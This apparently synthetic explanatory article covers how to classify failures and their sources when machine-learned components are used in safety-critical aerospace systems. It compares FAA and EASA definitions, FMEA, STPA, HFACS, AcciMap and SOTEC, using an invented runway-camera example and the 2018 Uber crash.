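# Classifying how AI can fail in safety-critical aerospace systems

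## What counts as a failure when part of an aircraft system has learned from data

Aerospace engineers are building artificial intelligence into systems whose failure can kill people, including landing aids for pilots, drones, tools for air traffic controllers, and software aboard spacecraft and military aircraft. Most of this AI is machine learning. A training procedure adjusts the parameters of a model, often a neural network, until its outputs match a large set of examples, so nobody writes the rules that turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output. The result, called a learned component, is part of a larger system of ordinary sensors, computers and software that people build, fly, maintain and regulate.

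Safety engineers classify failures so that they can look for them before an accident and compare them afterwards. They need to know both how a learned component can fail and why, which are easy to confuse. A list containing "wrong position", "poor training data" and "weak regulation" mixes a failure with two different kinds of cause, so an analyst who uses it may count one event three times.

### The vocabulary, and one case that uses all of it

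Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that standards and industries define "error", "fault" and "failure" differently, and adopts the definitions from an international vocabulary for software engineering. Under these definitions, an error is an erroneous state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, and a failure is the loss of a required function or the inability to perform it within specified limits.

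The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, uses different definitions. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", whether it stops or does the wrong thing. An error is a human mistake, either by crew or mechanics or in requirements, design or implementation. It may cause a failure but does not count as one. The FAA's list of definitions has no entry for "fault" or "hazard", but it includes "failure condition", which means the effect of failures and errors on the aeroplane and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the weather.

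Workable definitions can draw on both. An error is a human mistake, and a fault is the flaw it leaves in the system. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what it should, and a failure mode is the specific way it fails. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to an accident. A source of failure is a condition that caused or allowed a failure mode, and it can be technical, environmental, organisational, societal or political.

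In an invented example, a small passenger aircraft has a camera in its nose, and a neural network finds the runway in the camera's images and computes how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The autopilot uses that distance to steer. The maker planned forty nights of flights to collect training images, but managers stopped the flights after nine nights because the programme was running late.

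The cut schedule is an organisational source. Somebody then accepted the dataset as good enough, which was an error. The resulting fault is a dataset with too few night images and a network that therefore fits night scenes poorly. This fault may not show during months of daytime service. Then, on an approach to a dimly lit runway, the network places the centreline eight metres too far left, and no warning appears. That event is the failure, and "wrong position without a warning" is the failure mode. The autopilot follows this wrong position and the aircraft drifts off the centreline close to the ground, which is the hazard. The pilot may still prevent an accident by looking up in time and taking over.

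A different source, such as water on the lens, could produce the same failure mode. The same thin dataset could also lead to a different failure mode, such as no position at all, which is usually easier to survive because the crew notices it. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs, and asks designers to remove significant latent failures as far as is practical.

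Whether nine nights of images amount to a fault depends on the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the makers intend a system to work and the authorities have approved its use. If the domain includes night landings, the dataset is deficient. If the approval covers only daylight, the network may be sound, and the failure to investigate is its use at night. The term comes from automated driving. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an operational domain for the whole system and a narrower operational design domain for the part that contains the learned model. Engineers derive the second from the first and use it to decide what data they must collect. The limits can depend on each other, so the lowest permitted visibility might differ between noon and dusk. Because EASA gives developers little help with writing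 these definitions, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) proposes a tabular language for them.

### How aviation sets its targets

Civil aviation first classifies failures by their effects. Early in a project, analysts carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each aircraft function were missing or wrong. They do not yet need to know how designers will build the function. They assign each failure condition to one of five severity classes, which determines how rare the condition must be. The table gives the FAA's classes and the assurance level that normally goes with each.

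| Severity class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
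| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

The severity of a failure depends on its effect, not on the failure mode. For example, *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) assesses an experimental system in which neural networks use electrical behaviour to identify the type of light plugged into an aircraft's computer. One of its failure modes is wrong detection. Confusing two colours of lamp has no safety effect. Classing a healthy lamp as broken leads to early maintenance, which is minor. Classing a broken lamp as healthy is major, because the light stays dark when needed. Driving some other device as though it were a lamp could start a fire,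 which is catastrophic.

The one-in-a-billion figure has a rougher origin than its precision suggests. The FAA traces it to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority took severe accidents to occur about once in a million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which gives one in ten million. Checking that the combined probability of all such accidents met this target proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

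10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, accumulate 90 million hours. At a rate of one occurrence per billion flight hours, a given catastrophic condition would be expected 0.09 times across the whole fleet. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test programme can confirm such a rate directly, and engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. The FAA warns that the figure is neither an accident-rate goal nor sufficient evidence by itself. A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

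Calculations of this sort work for hardware that breaks at random, but not for design mistakes, and EASA notes that aviation does not put a number on software reliability at all. Aviation relies instead on *development assurance*, which is planned, documented work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The amount of work depends on the severity class. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the scale, which runs from level A, the most rigorous, to level E. A part does not always have the same level as the function it serves. In one common arrangement, a simple monitor built to level A checks a complicated function built to level C and cuts off the function's output when it looks wrong.

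In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of the same system, writes down how each can fail, and traces each failure up to its effect on the aircraft. For the runway camera, one row might say that the position output is wrong and gives no warning, so the autopilot steers to a false line and the aircraft leaves the centreline. The row would also note that only the pilot can detect the failure. Fault trees work in the other direction, from an unwanted event down to its causes. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe control actions, even where no part has broken.

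FMEA had limits long before machine learning. The FAA acknowledges that it is impractical to apply to every part of a modern microcircuit-based unit, so analysts often work with functions instead. It also notes that analysts usually record only the dominant failure modes and can miss obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch it.

### Why a learned component strains the system

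Development assurance depends on requirements. Engineers write down what the aircraft must do, break that into requirements for systems and then for software, and test each piece against its requirements. They can't complete this breakdown for a learned component. They can require that the camera find the runway, but nobody knows how to describe a runway in terms of pixels, which is why they train a network. The training data then serve as the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that this specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the right output for an input between training examples lies between the outputs for those examples. The report adds that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty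 meeting this assumption.

A network does not wear out either. On a healthy computer, it will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Khlaaf uses this point to argue against FMEA, which was developed around hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers have measured how often. Software failures are instead systematic, meaning that they come from the design and only changing it removes them. On this view, looking for a network's failure rates distracts from the design problems that matter.

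The argument is right about rates but goes too far if it means that nobody should list failure modes. The FAA notes that systems that warn of wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground, may have complex software, but their possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict. Similarly, one can list the ways the runway camera's output could fail, and work out the consequences, without understanding the network. But one cannot tell from the list how often each failure will happen.

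Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining how likely a network is to make a mistake per flight hour. They mention one team that claimed to have done it for an aviation system but did not make its explanation public. An engineer can count a network's mistakes on a set of test images, but this gives a rate per image, under the conditions in which the images were taken. To convert that rate into a probability per flight hour, the engineer must know how often each condition will arise in service and whether mistakes cluster. The camera's mistakes do cluster on dark approaches, where one bad frame follows another.

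Redundancy also helps less than usual. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But two copies of the same network share the same gap in their night images, so the second copy offers no protection against it. If a maker cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure.

The hardest problem is that a learned component can be wrong even when everything works as built. In the example, the camera's lens is clean, its processor is sound, and its software runs exactly the network that training produced. The FAA's phrase "no longer functions as intended" suits a pump that worked yesterday better than it suits the camera, which never worked properly on dark runways. The National Academies committee expects learned perception always to make some mistakes, partly because training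 favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, and wants designers to plan for them. A system can guard against these mistakes by refusing to operate outside its approved conditions, but if another learned component has to recognise those conditions, that component will also make mistakes.

Ordinary software also fails systematically and does not wear out, and aviation has managed it for decades. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) notes that the limits of fault trees and FMEA apply to systems without AI too, though machine learning and the transfer of work from people to machines may aggravate them. Learned components differ mainly in lacking a specification. Aviation accepted ordinary software without a failure rate because developers could trace the code back to requirements and check it. For learned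 components, EASA instead proposes *learning assurance*, which examines the data, the training process and the model's performance on new inputs.

### Where aerospace uses AI in late 2026

AI in cockpits and control rooms is still mostly at the research stage. Stroeve and colleagues, writing in July 2026, place it at levels 1 to 6 of the nine-level scale of technology maturity, which cover concepts, laboratory work and demonstrations. They knew of no AI system with even a medium degree of automation in live aviation operations, so they illustrated their assessment method with a prototype that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. This is consistent with the more optimistic account that EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific authorities in September, which described AI as moving into practical applications. EASA's list covers assistance to aircrew and controllers, flight operations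 support, drones, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis, and several of these do not involve controlling an aircraft in flight.

Luettig and colleagues examined 70 articles on aerospace AI in 2024. Of these, 39 per cent concerned flight management and operation, 34 per cent predictive maintenance, 23 per cent security and surveillance, and 4 per cent air traffic management. Only three of the applications they identified fell into the hazardous class. They also reported that commercial aircraft carried no AI components at that time, not even in their entertainment systems.

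Military and space programmes have gone further in flight. In 2023 the US Air Force let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock combat against a crewed fighter, with safety pilots aboard. The European Space Agency's small satellite Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, carried a neural network that discarded cloudy images before transmission. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), names safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps for autonomy aboard air and space vehicles. It also distinguishes autonomy from AI, which people often confuse. An autonomous system pursues goals within delegated authority and with little or no human intervention. Engineers can build one without machine learning, and much AI only informs a person who then decides.

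EASA grades AI along that second line, by how much authority the human keeps. The EASA concept paper of 2024 has six grades:

| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority left to the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Marking the runway on a pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps the human to choose an action | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm |
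| 2A | Acts under direction; the human can check every decision and step in | Full | Continuing an automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares out tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the human can override it when alerted | Limited | A fleet of drones with one remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A drone flight that no person monitors |

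In its September paper, EASA also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into a decision. The 2024 guidance stopped at Level 2. A proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3.

The levels measure a system's authority, not the danger it poses. A Level 1A display that shows the runway in the wrong place in fog could contribute to a crash, while a Level 3B system that counts birds from a drone over an empty marsh may pose very little danger. An analyst therefore also needs the severity class. EASA uses both, and it intends to keep AI out of the most critical functions while experience is limited. For airborne systems using supervised learning, in which the training examples include the correct answers, it will at first refuse learned components that need assurance level A or B.

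### Failure modes and sources

The most useful distinction for classifying AI failures is between failure modes, which technical categories mostly describe, and sources, which environmental, organisational, societal and political categories mostly describe. "Wrong position without a warning" describes what the runway camera did. Darkness, the cancelled flights, a remote town's demand for an evening service and a government that left its regulator too short of staff to question the dataset would all be reasons why it happened or why nobody stopped it. The technical description and all four sources can apply to the same failure, so counts by source may add up to more than the number of failures.

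Some sources are technical, such as the thin training set and the lack of any check on the network's confidence. Whether something is a source or a failure mode also depends on which part of the system is under study. The wrong position is the failure mode in an analysis of the network, but it is a source in an analysis of the autopilot, where the failure mode is steering to a false line. Anyone who fills in a classification therefore has to state first which system, or which part of it, the failure modes belong to.

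## Choosing a classification scheme

The most useful classification scheme depends largely on the system under study. A maker examining the runway camera's network needs a list of the ways its output can go wrong. An investigator asking why a regulator approved the camera needs a scheme that includes regulators. Safety researchers have built schemes for both tasks and for several in between, some long before aircraft used neural networks. No published standard appears to use exactly the five sources (technical, environmental, organisational, societal and political), so anyone who works with them needs to know how they correspond to existing schemes.

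### From the crew up to the government

Aviation has its own scheme for classifying human causes of accidents, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Shappell and Weigmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, report that investigators have implicated human error in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. Most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error, so analysts struggled to use the records to find remedies. HFACS gave them a fixed set of categories for coding each accident. The US Navy used it first, according to *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024), an article in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety. HFACS draws heavily on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up.

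The analyst starts with the crew and works upwards through four layers:

- Unsafe acts are errors of decision, skill or perception, and violations of rules, which may be routine or exceptional.
- Preconditions for unsafe acts include fatigue, illness and poor coordination within the crew. Later versions add the physical surroundings and the design of the equipment.
- Unsafe supervision includes scheduling a tired crew, or leaving a known problem uncorrected.
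- Organisational influences are the organisation's resources, working climate and procedures.

If the pilot in the runway example looks up too late, HFACS has a code for the lapse, another for a confusing display and another for an airline that never trained its crews to distrust the camera. It has no obvious code for the network's failure. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, observe that HFACS treats complacency, distraction and confusion in detail but does not focus on technology. Its top level is also the crew's own organisation, so it leaves out the manufacturer's managers who stopped the night flights and, above them, the regulator and the government that funds it.

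Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, drew a very different conclusion from the same figure of 70 to 80 per cent. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argues that people at work never follow written rules to the letter, because no instruction can cover every local condition or the other tasks competing for a worker's time. Civil servants can go on strike by obeying all their rules. An investigator can therefore nearly always find somebody close to an accident who broke a rule, and almost automatically reaches a verdict of human error, which may be true but explains little.

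Rasmussen argues that daily practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe because staff look for ways to save effort and managers press for lower costs. Each step looks reasonable to the person taking it. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people responsible for ship design, harbour berths, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules had each made choices that suited their own department. None of them could see how much their choices relied on defences that other departments were weakening, and one more slip was then enough to capsize the ship.

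To study such drift, Rasmussen divides the system into levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, the staff and the work, with the hazardous physical process underneath. Laws, rules and plans pass down through the levels, while reports and accident reviews pass up. Outside pressures include public opinion, markets, changes in education and new technology. Technology changes faster than management, which changes faster than legislation. Machine learning has made this mismatch worse since 1997.

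Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, developed a set of diagrams from these levels because hazards now change too quickly for safety work to rest on past accidents. The best known is the AcciMap. The analyst draws one horizontal band for each level, writes in each band the decisions, conditions and events that shaped an accident, and joins them with arrows. An AcciMap for the runway camera, supposing that the approach ended in a crash, might contain these entries:

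| Band | Entry | Where its arrow leads |
|---|---|---|
| Government | A budget that leaves the regulator short of staff | The approval |
| Regulators and associations | Approval for night use without questions about the dataset | The evening flights |
| Local government and company management | A remote town asks for an evening service; the maker's managers stop the night flights after nine nights | The evening flights; the thin dataset |
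| Technical and operational management | Engineers accept the dataset as good enough; the airline schedules evening flights | The network's error; the approach in the dark |
| Physical processes and people's actions | The network places the centreline eight metres too far left, the autopilot follows and the pilot looks up too late | The crash |
| Equipment and surroundings | No check on the network's confidence; a dimly lit runway | The missing warning; the network's error |

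Investigators can merge several AcciMaps into a general one for a type of accident. They can also draw companion maps of the people who could have changed the course of events and the information that passed between them. An AcciMap's bands have no fixed categories, which suits an unfamiliar technology whose causes of accidents have not yet been listed. However, two analysts may map the same crash differently, and it is hard to tally causes across many maps.

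### Accidents in which every part works

The engineer Nancy Leveson also thinks in levels but treats safety as a problem of control in her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part can fail often without causing harm if the rest of the system allows for it, and parts that all work as designed can still interact to cause an accident.

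In Leveson's model, a controller acts on a process to keep it within limits, which she calls safety constraints. The controller may be an autopilot, a pilot, an airline manager or a regulator. Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: goals, including the constraints; a way to act on the process; a way to observe it; and a model of how it behaves and what state it is in. Many accidents happen because that model no longer matches the actual process. In the runway example, the autopilot steers accurately according to its stored position, but that position puts the aircraft on the centreline when it is really eight metres to the left.

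Analysts use the model before an accident through system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

1. They define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint. For the camera, the constraint could be that the aircraft stays within a set distance of the centreline below a set height.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. The autopilot controls the aircraft's path using the camera's output, the pilot supervises the autopilot, the airline supervises the pilot, and the regulator approves and monitors the whole.
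3. They go through every control action and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, for example through false feedback, a wrong model or a command that never reaches the controls.

The third step uses four kinds of control error: a necessary action may be missing, an action may be unsafe in itself, it may come at the wrong time, or it may stop too soon or go on too long. If the action is taking over from the autopilot, for example, the pilot might never do it, might do it when the autopilot was right and steer off the line, might do it too low to recover, or might hand control back while the camera is still wrong. The fourth step includes the nine nights of training images as one reason the camera's feedback is false, and the analysis doesn't require an estimate of how often the network fails.

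Constraints can also limit where people use a system. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Dobbe draws two possible remedies from the investigation. The maker could rebuild the vision system to detect predictable cases such as a crossing lorry, or confine the system to places where missing one cannot create a hazard. Aviation applies the second remedy when it defines an operational design domain.

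STPA is weak where nobody can say what safe behaviour would be. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safer Complex Systems* that Leveson's model, like FMEA and fault trees, needs system objectives to measure against, and that in complex systems these may be missing or in conflict. STPA can still be used for a learned component that detects runways, because it needs the permitted distance from the centreline, which any pilot or regulator can supply, rather than a specification of a runway in pixels, which engineers cannot write. The objection applies more strongly to a tool that helps controllers sequence arrivals, where each decision affects safety, delay and fuel, and these can conflict.

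The analyst decides how far the control structure extends. If it stops at the cockpit, the analysis covers only the technical system and the pilot. Extending it to the airline, the regulator and the legislature brings in organisational and political sources of failure, but the method does not require this. After an accident, investigators can apply the same model through a companion method called CAST, working back from the loss to the controls that should have prevented it.

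### The Uber crash and the schemes that use it

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, built a classification scheme from the record of a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, the first time an autonomous vehicle had killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators, Uber's own reviewers and journalists examined the company so closely that the crash became one of the best documented failures of an autonomous system.

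The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It had no rule that a pedestrian outside an official crossing might be trying to cross, so when she was in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and adjusted the car's course slightly. At 1.2 seconds it classified her as a bicycle and registered an emergency.

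The car still did not brake. Engineers had added a one-second pause, called action suppression, to stop it from braking sharply for false alarms. At 39 miles an hour, the car travelled about 17 metres in that second. The alarm for the human operator sounded only when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software not to apply emergency braking once a crash was imminent, because it relied on the operator to do that. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision. Police calculated that Herzberg would have got clear if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet.

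The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking system would probably have prevented the death, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. The operator had looked away from the road 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television programme. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. Uber had no safety management system, no dedicated safety manager and no routine check on whether operators were watching the road. It had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its permission to test there.

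Macrae coded 48 documents about the crash, compared the codes and grouped them into five sources of risk, whose initials give the scheme its name, SOTEC. Each source includes four or five patterns of failure.

| SOTEC source | Patterns | Example from the Uber case |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the parts depend on one another | Disruption amplifiers, failure cascades, vigilance dependencies, test permeabilities | Safety rested on one person's unbroken attention |
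| Organisational: supervision, expertise, safety management and oversight | Invisible automation, governance gaps, regulatory voids, supervisory degradation, competency limits | Nobody had the job of managing operational safety |
| Technological: what the machine can and cannot do | Automation immaturity, capability constraints, hazard masking, sensitivity smoothing, autonomy reliance | Reclassifying an object erased its track |
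| Epistemic: what people know and fail to learn | Learning lag, operational disengagement, insensitivity to experience, simulatory inattention, competitive secrecy | Test drivers often met people crossing mid-road, but the software still handled them badly |
| Cultural: shared values, beliefs and habits | Performative production, existential pressure, concern quashing, developmental disintegration, presumptive reliability | Reported pressure to run up as many autonomous miles as possible |

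The evidence is uneven across the table. Of the 48 documents, 18 came from the federal investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 from the press. The facts about braking and classification come from the investigators' work. Several of the cultural patterns are based mostly on journalists' accounts from inside the company, and Macrae often writes "reportedly" in those passages. Macrae calls the scheme provisional because it comes from one crash of one developmental car.

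The patterns also overlap. Action suppression illustrates four of them under three sources: it amplified a disruption and fed a cascade (both structural), the operator could not see it working (organisational), and it smoothed away a warning (technological). The cut from two operators to one likewise appears under organisational, epistemic and cultural sources. This overlap helps in understanding one accident, because it shows how a single decision did damage in several ways, but it is a serious problem when counting causes across many accidents, because one engineering choice, action suppression, is counted four times.

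SOTEC can also help before anything has gone wrong. Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, used it on a swarm of twenty small robots being developed to store and fetch belongings in a public cloakroom. Macrae had supplied no procedure, so they wrote one. They went through the definition of each source of risk with the robots' engineers to find possible risks, built scenarios from the answers and derived requirements that a regulator could set. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, used the scheme as the starting template for 40 interviews about AI in healthcare, and from them added sources of resilience to the sources of risk. Other researchers have since applied SOTEC to aviation.

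McDermid and colleagues used the Uber crash as one of many cases for a broader scheme. Engineering X, a collaboration founded by Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, commissioned it from the University of York. The scheme has three layers. Governance covers regulation, standards and law, management covers the organisations that design and run a system, and the task and technical layer covers the machinery and the people who work with it. The scheme openly draws on Rasmussen, but it combines several of his six levels of people and organisations and adds more engineering.

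Six elements apply across these layers. Causes of complexity lead to consequences, which lead to systemic failures, meaning failures of the whole system rather than one part. Controls at design time and during operation can interrupt this sequence, while exacerbating factors weaken the controls. At the governance layer, for example, a weak scientific basis for a new technology can make standards lag behind it, which can lead to inadequate regulatory control. In the scheme's analysis of the Uber crash, a complicated street environment is a cause and the transfer of risk to a pedestrian is a consequence.

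McDermid and colleagues also apply the scheme to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic system that used no machine learning repeatedly pushed the nose down. They class the FAA's decision to let the type keep flying after the first crash as a failure of regulatory control, and the pilots' extreme difficulty in overriding the system as an "authority mismatch". Both are systemic failures, in different layers, and an analysis of parts alone would have missed them. McDermid and colleagues call the scheme descriptive at this stage. It provides a common language for describing a system or an accident, but does not yet link specific causes to specific failures closely enough to predict anything.

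### Lists for finding causes

Many engineers will start with the FMEA their project already requires, rather than with an accident or a control diagram. Winter and colleagues report the common criticism that FMEA neglects how people use a product and how different levels of a complex system interact. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) try to widen the method while keeping its rows. Their AI-FMEA lists twelve failure modes, each with its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. The row for overconfidence, which fits the runway camera well, lists weak estimates of uncertainty as a cause, confident errors as a signal, and letting the system decline to answer as a control.

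Pan and colleagues assign each failure mode to one or more of four levels: the technical component, the loop in which the system senses and acts, the behaviour of an AI agent, and the network of agents and its governance. Besides the usual technical causes, they include human, organisational and governance ones, such as automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), unclear rules about when to call for help, and weak control over changes.

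These additions cover less than their names suggest. The causes listed in the table's rows are largely technical. Most of the human and organisational causes appear in the surrounding discussion, as conditions that affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. "Governance" mostly means the arrangements among AI agents and the people overseeing them, so the table has no row for a parliament or an aviation authority. Several modes, such as poisoned memory and fabricated text, concern agents built on language models and would not arise in a camera that reports a distance. An aviation analyst would also need to add a column for severity.

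The list closest to the five sources is older and was made for a different problem. Leong and colleagues wanted people in safety meetings to keep track of doubts that nobody could yet settle, such as a junior engineer's unspoken worry that a pilot will be overloaded. They reviewed work on more than 30 safety topics and sorted the causes into six factors: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. Their diagram is called HOT-PIE, after the initials.

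Leong and colleagues divide the environment into a physical part, which includes weather, lighting, noise and terrain, and a non-physical part, which includes social, cultural, economic, political, regulatory and legal conditions. Together with organisation and technology, these cover all five sources, though society and politics share one heading. Some categories overlap, with regulation and culture appearing under both organisational policy and the non-physical environment. The list also predates most work on learned components in aviation, and an analyst would have to decide whether a sparse set of training images belongs under technology or information. Leong and colleagues warn against relying on the list as a complete checklist. It is meant to prompt questions that analysts have not yet asked.

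### How the schemes fit the five sources

The table shows where each scheme places each of the five sources. "No category" means that an analyst would have to create a category for the source or force it into another one.

| Scheme | Technical | Environmental | Organisational | Societal | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's levels and AcciMap | Physical process and equipment | Surroundings, in the same band as equipment | Company, management and staff | No level; public opinion and markets act from outside | Government and regulators |
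| HFACS | Equipment design, as it affects the crew | Physical surroundings, as they affect the crew | Supervision and organisational influences | No category | No category |
| Leveson's model and STPA | Controllers, sensors and controlled process | Worst-case conditions that turn a hazard into an accident | Managers, if the analyst draws them in | No category | Regulators and legislators, if the analyst draws them in |
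| Engineering X framework | Task and technical layer | A cause of complexity within the task and technical layer | Management layer | No layer; differing views of risk are one factor | Governance layer |
| SOTEC | Technological, part of structural | No category | Organisational, cultural, parts of structural and epistemic | No category; competition appears as a pressure on the company | "Regulatory voids", one pattern under organisational |
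| AI-FMEA | Most failure modes and causes | Operating environment, mainly software and data | Some causes, mainly in the accompanying discussion | No category | No category |
| HOT-PIE | Technology | Physical environment | Organisation and process | Social and cultural entries under non-physical environment | Political, regulatory and legal entries under the same heading |

The societal column has the fewest entries. Most of these schemes began with engineers or accident investigators, who can interview a manager or read a regulation but cannot easily show that public enthusiasm for drones contributed to a particular crash. Even SOTEC's cultural source covers only habits and beliefs inside a company. SOTEC also has no category for the physical environment. The Uber crash happened at night, but an analyst using SOTEC can record the darkness only as something the technology failed to handle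 well. An aviation analyst who adopts SOTEC should add weather, light and terrain.

One gap in the five sources is that they have no separate category for the human operator. HFACS gives the operator its two lowest layers, HOT-PIE makes "human" one of its six factors, and Rasmussen has a level for staff. STPA treats the pilot as another controller, whose model of the aircraft may be wrong. SOTEC covers the Uber operator's role under several sources, mainly through the company's reliance on the operator's vigilance and its failure to support it. Omitting the operator has some merit, because the analyst must then ask what made a lapse likely instead of stopping at "pilot error". But the analyst should still record what the pilot did, most simply by entering the action as an event and then assigning a source to whatever contributed to it.

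The five sources also have no category for limits of knowledge. If the maker did not know about dark runways because it stopped its test flights early, the source is organisational. A weakness in a network that no test then in use would have revealed is harder to classify. SOTEC puts both under its epistemic source, and Macrae separates local gaps in working knowledge from deeper ones, where the underlying science is wrong or missing. HOT-PIE has a factor for information, and Leong and colleagues also distinguish what people know they do not know from what has never occurred to them. McDermid and colleagues list a weak scientific basis among their causes of complexity. HFACS covers little of this beyond the crew's own misjudgements. Anyone using the five sources can add a line to each case stating what was not known, who did not know it and whether anyone could have known it.

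### Matching the scheme to the job

Before an accident there are no events to trace, so the analyst needs a method that generates possibilities, such as FMEA or STPA. HFACS, AcciMap and CAST work on events, so they are most useful after an accident. SOTEC and HOT-PIE are collections of prompts that can be used before or after an accident, though neither shows that the analyst has considered every possibility. HUCAN, the framework of Stroeve and colleagues, has ten assessment areas for evaluating an aviation design before it enters service.

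FMEA is the natural choice for a single component, such as the runway camera, with parts of AI-FMEA added if the component has learned from data. STPA is better for a whole operation, because the danger may lie in the handover between autopilot and pilot, even when nothing has failed. The two methods can be used together. For example, "wrong position without a warning" is a failure mode in the camera's FMEA and then becomes false feedback in the STPA of the landing. Leong and colleagues worked through an example of using their six factors within STPA, which is a practical way to include regulators, markets and weather when engineers would otherwise discuss only software.

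A scheme suited to understanding one case is poorly suited to counting many. An investigator with a single crash should welcome overlapping categories, so an AcciMap with SOTEC's patterns as prompts is a good combination. A regulator with 300 reports of bad drone landings needs a small number of categories with written rules for applying them, or two members of staff will code the same report differently. HFACS offers such categories for the crew and its organisation. The five sources can be used to classify failures in the wider system if the regulator decides in advance whether staff may assign a report several sources or only a main one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, has its own coding schemes for this kind of work.

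Calculating failure rates also requires a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes, but decline to calculate rates from them where nobody recorded usage. They could calculate rates for self-driving cars tested in California, because the companies reported both the miles driven and each time a car left autonomous mode, which happened 479 times in the data they used. For the runway camera, the equivalent of miles driven is the number of approaches, broken down at least by day and night. Ten false positions in 200,000 approaches is a low overall rate, but if all ten occurred in the 400 approaches flown in the dark, the rate at night is one in 40.

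## Listing the technical failure modes of a learned component

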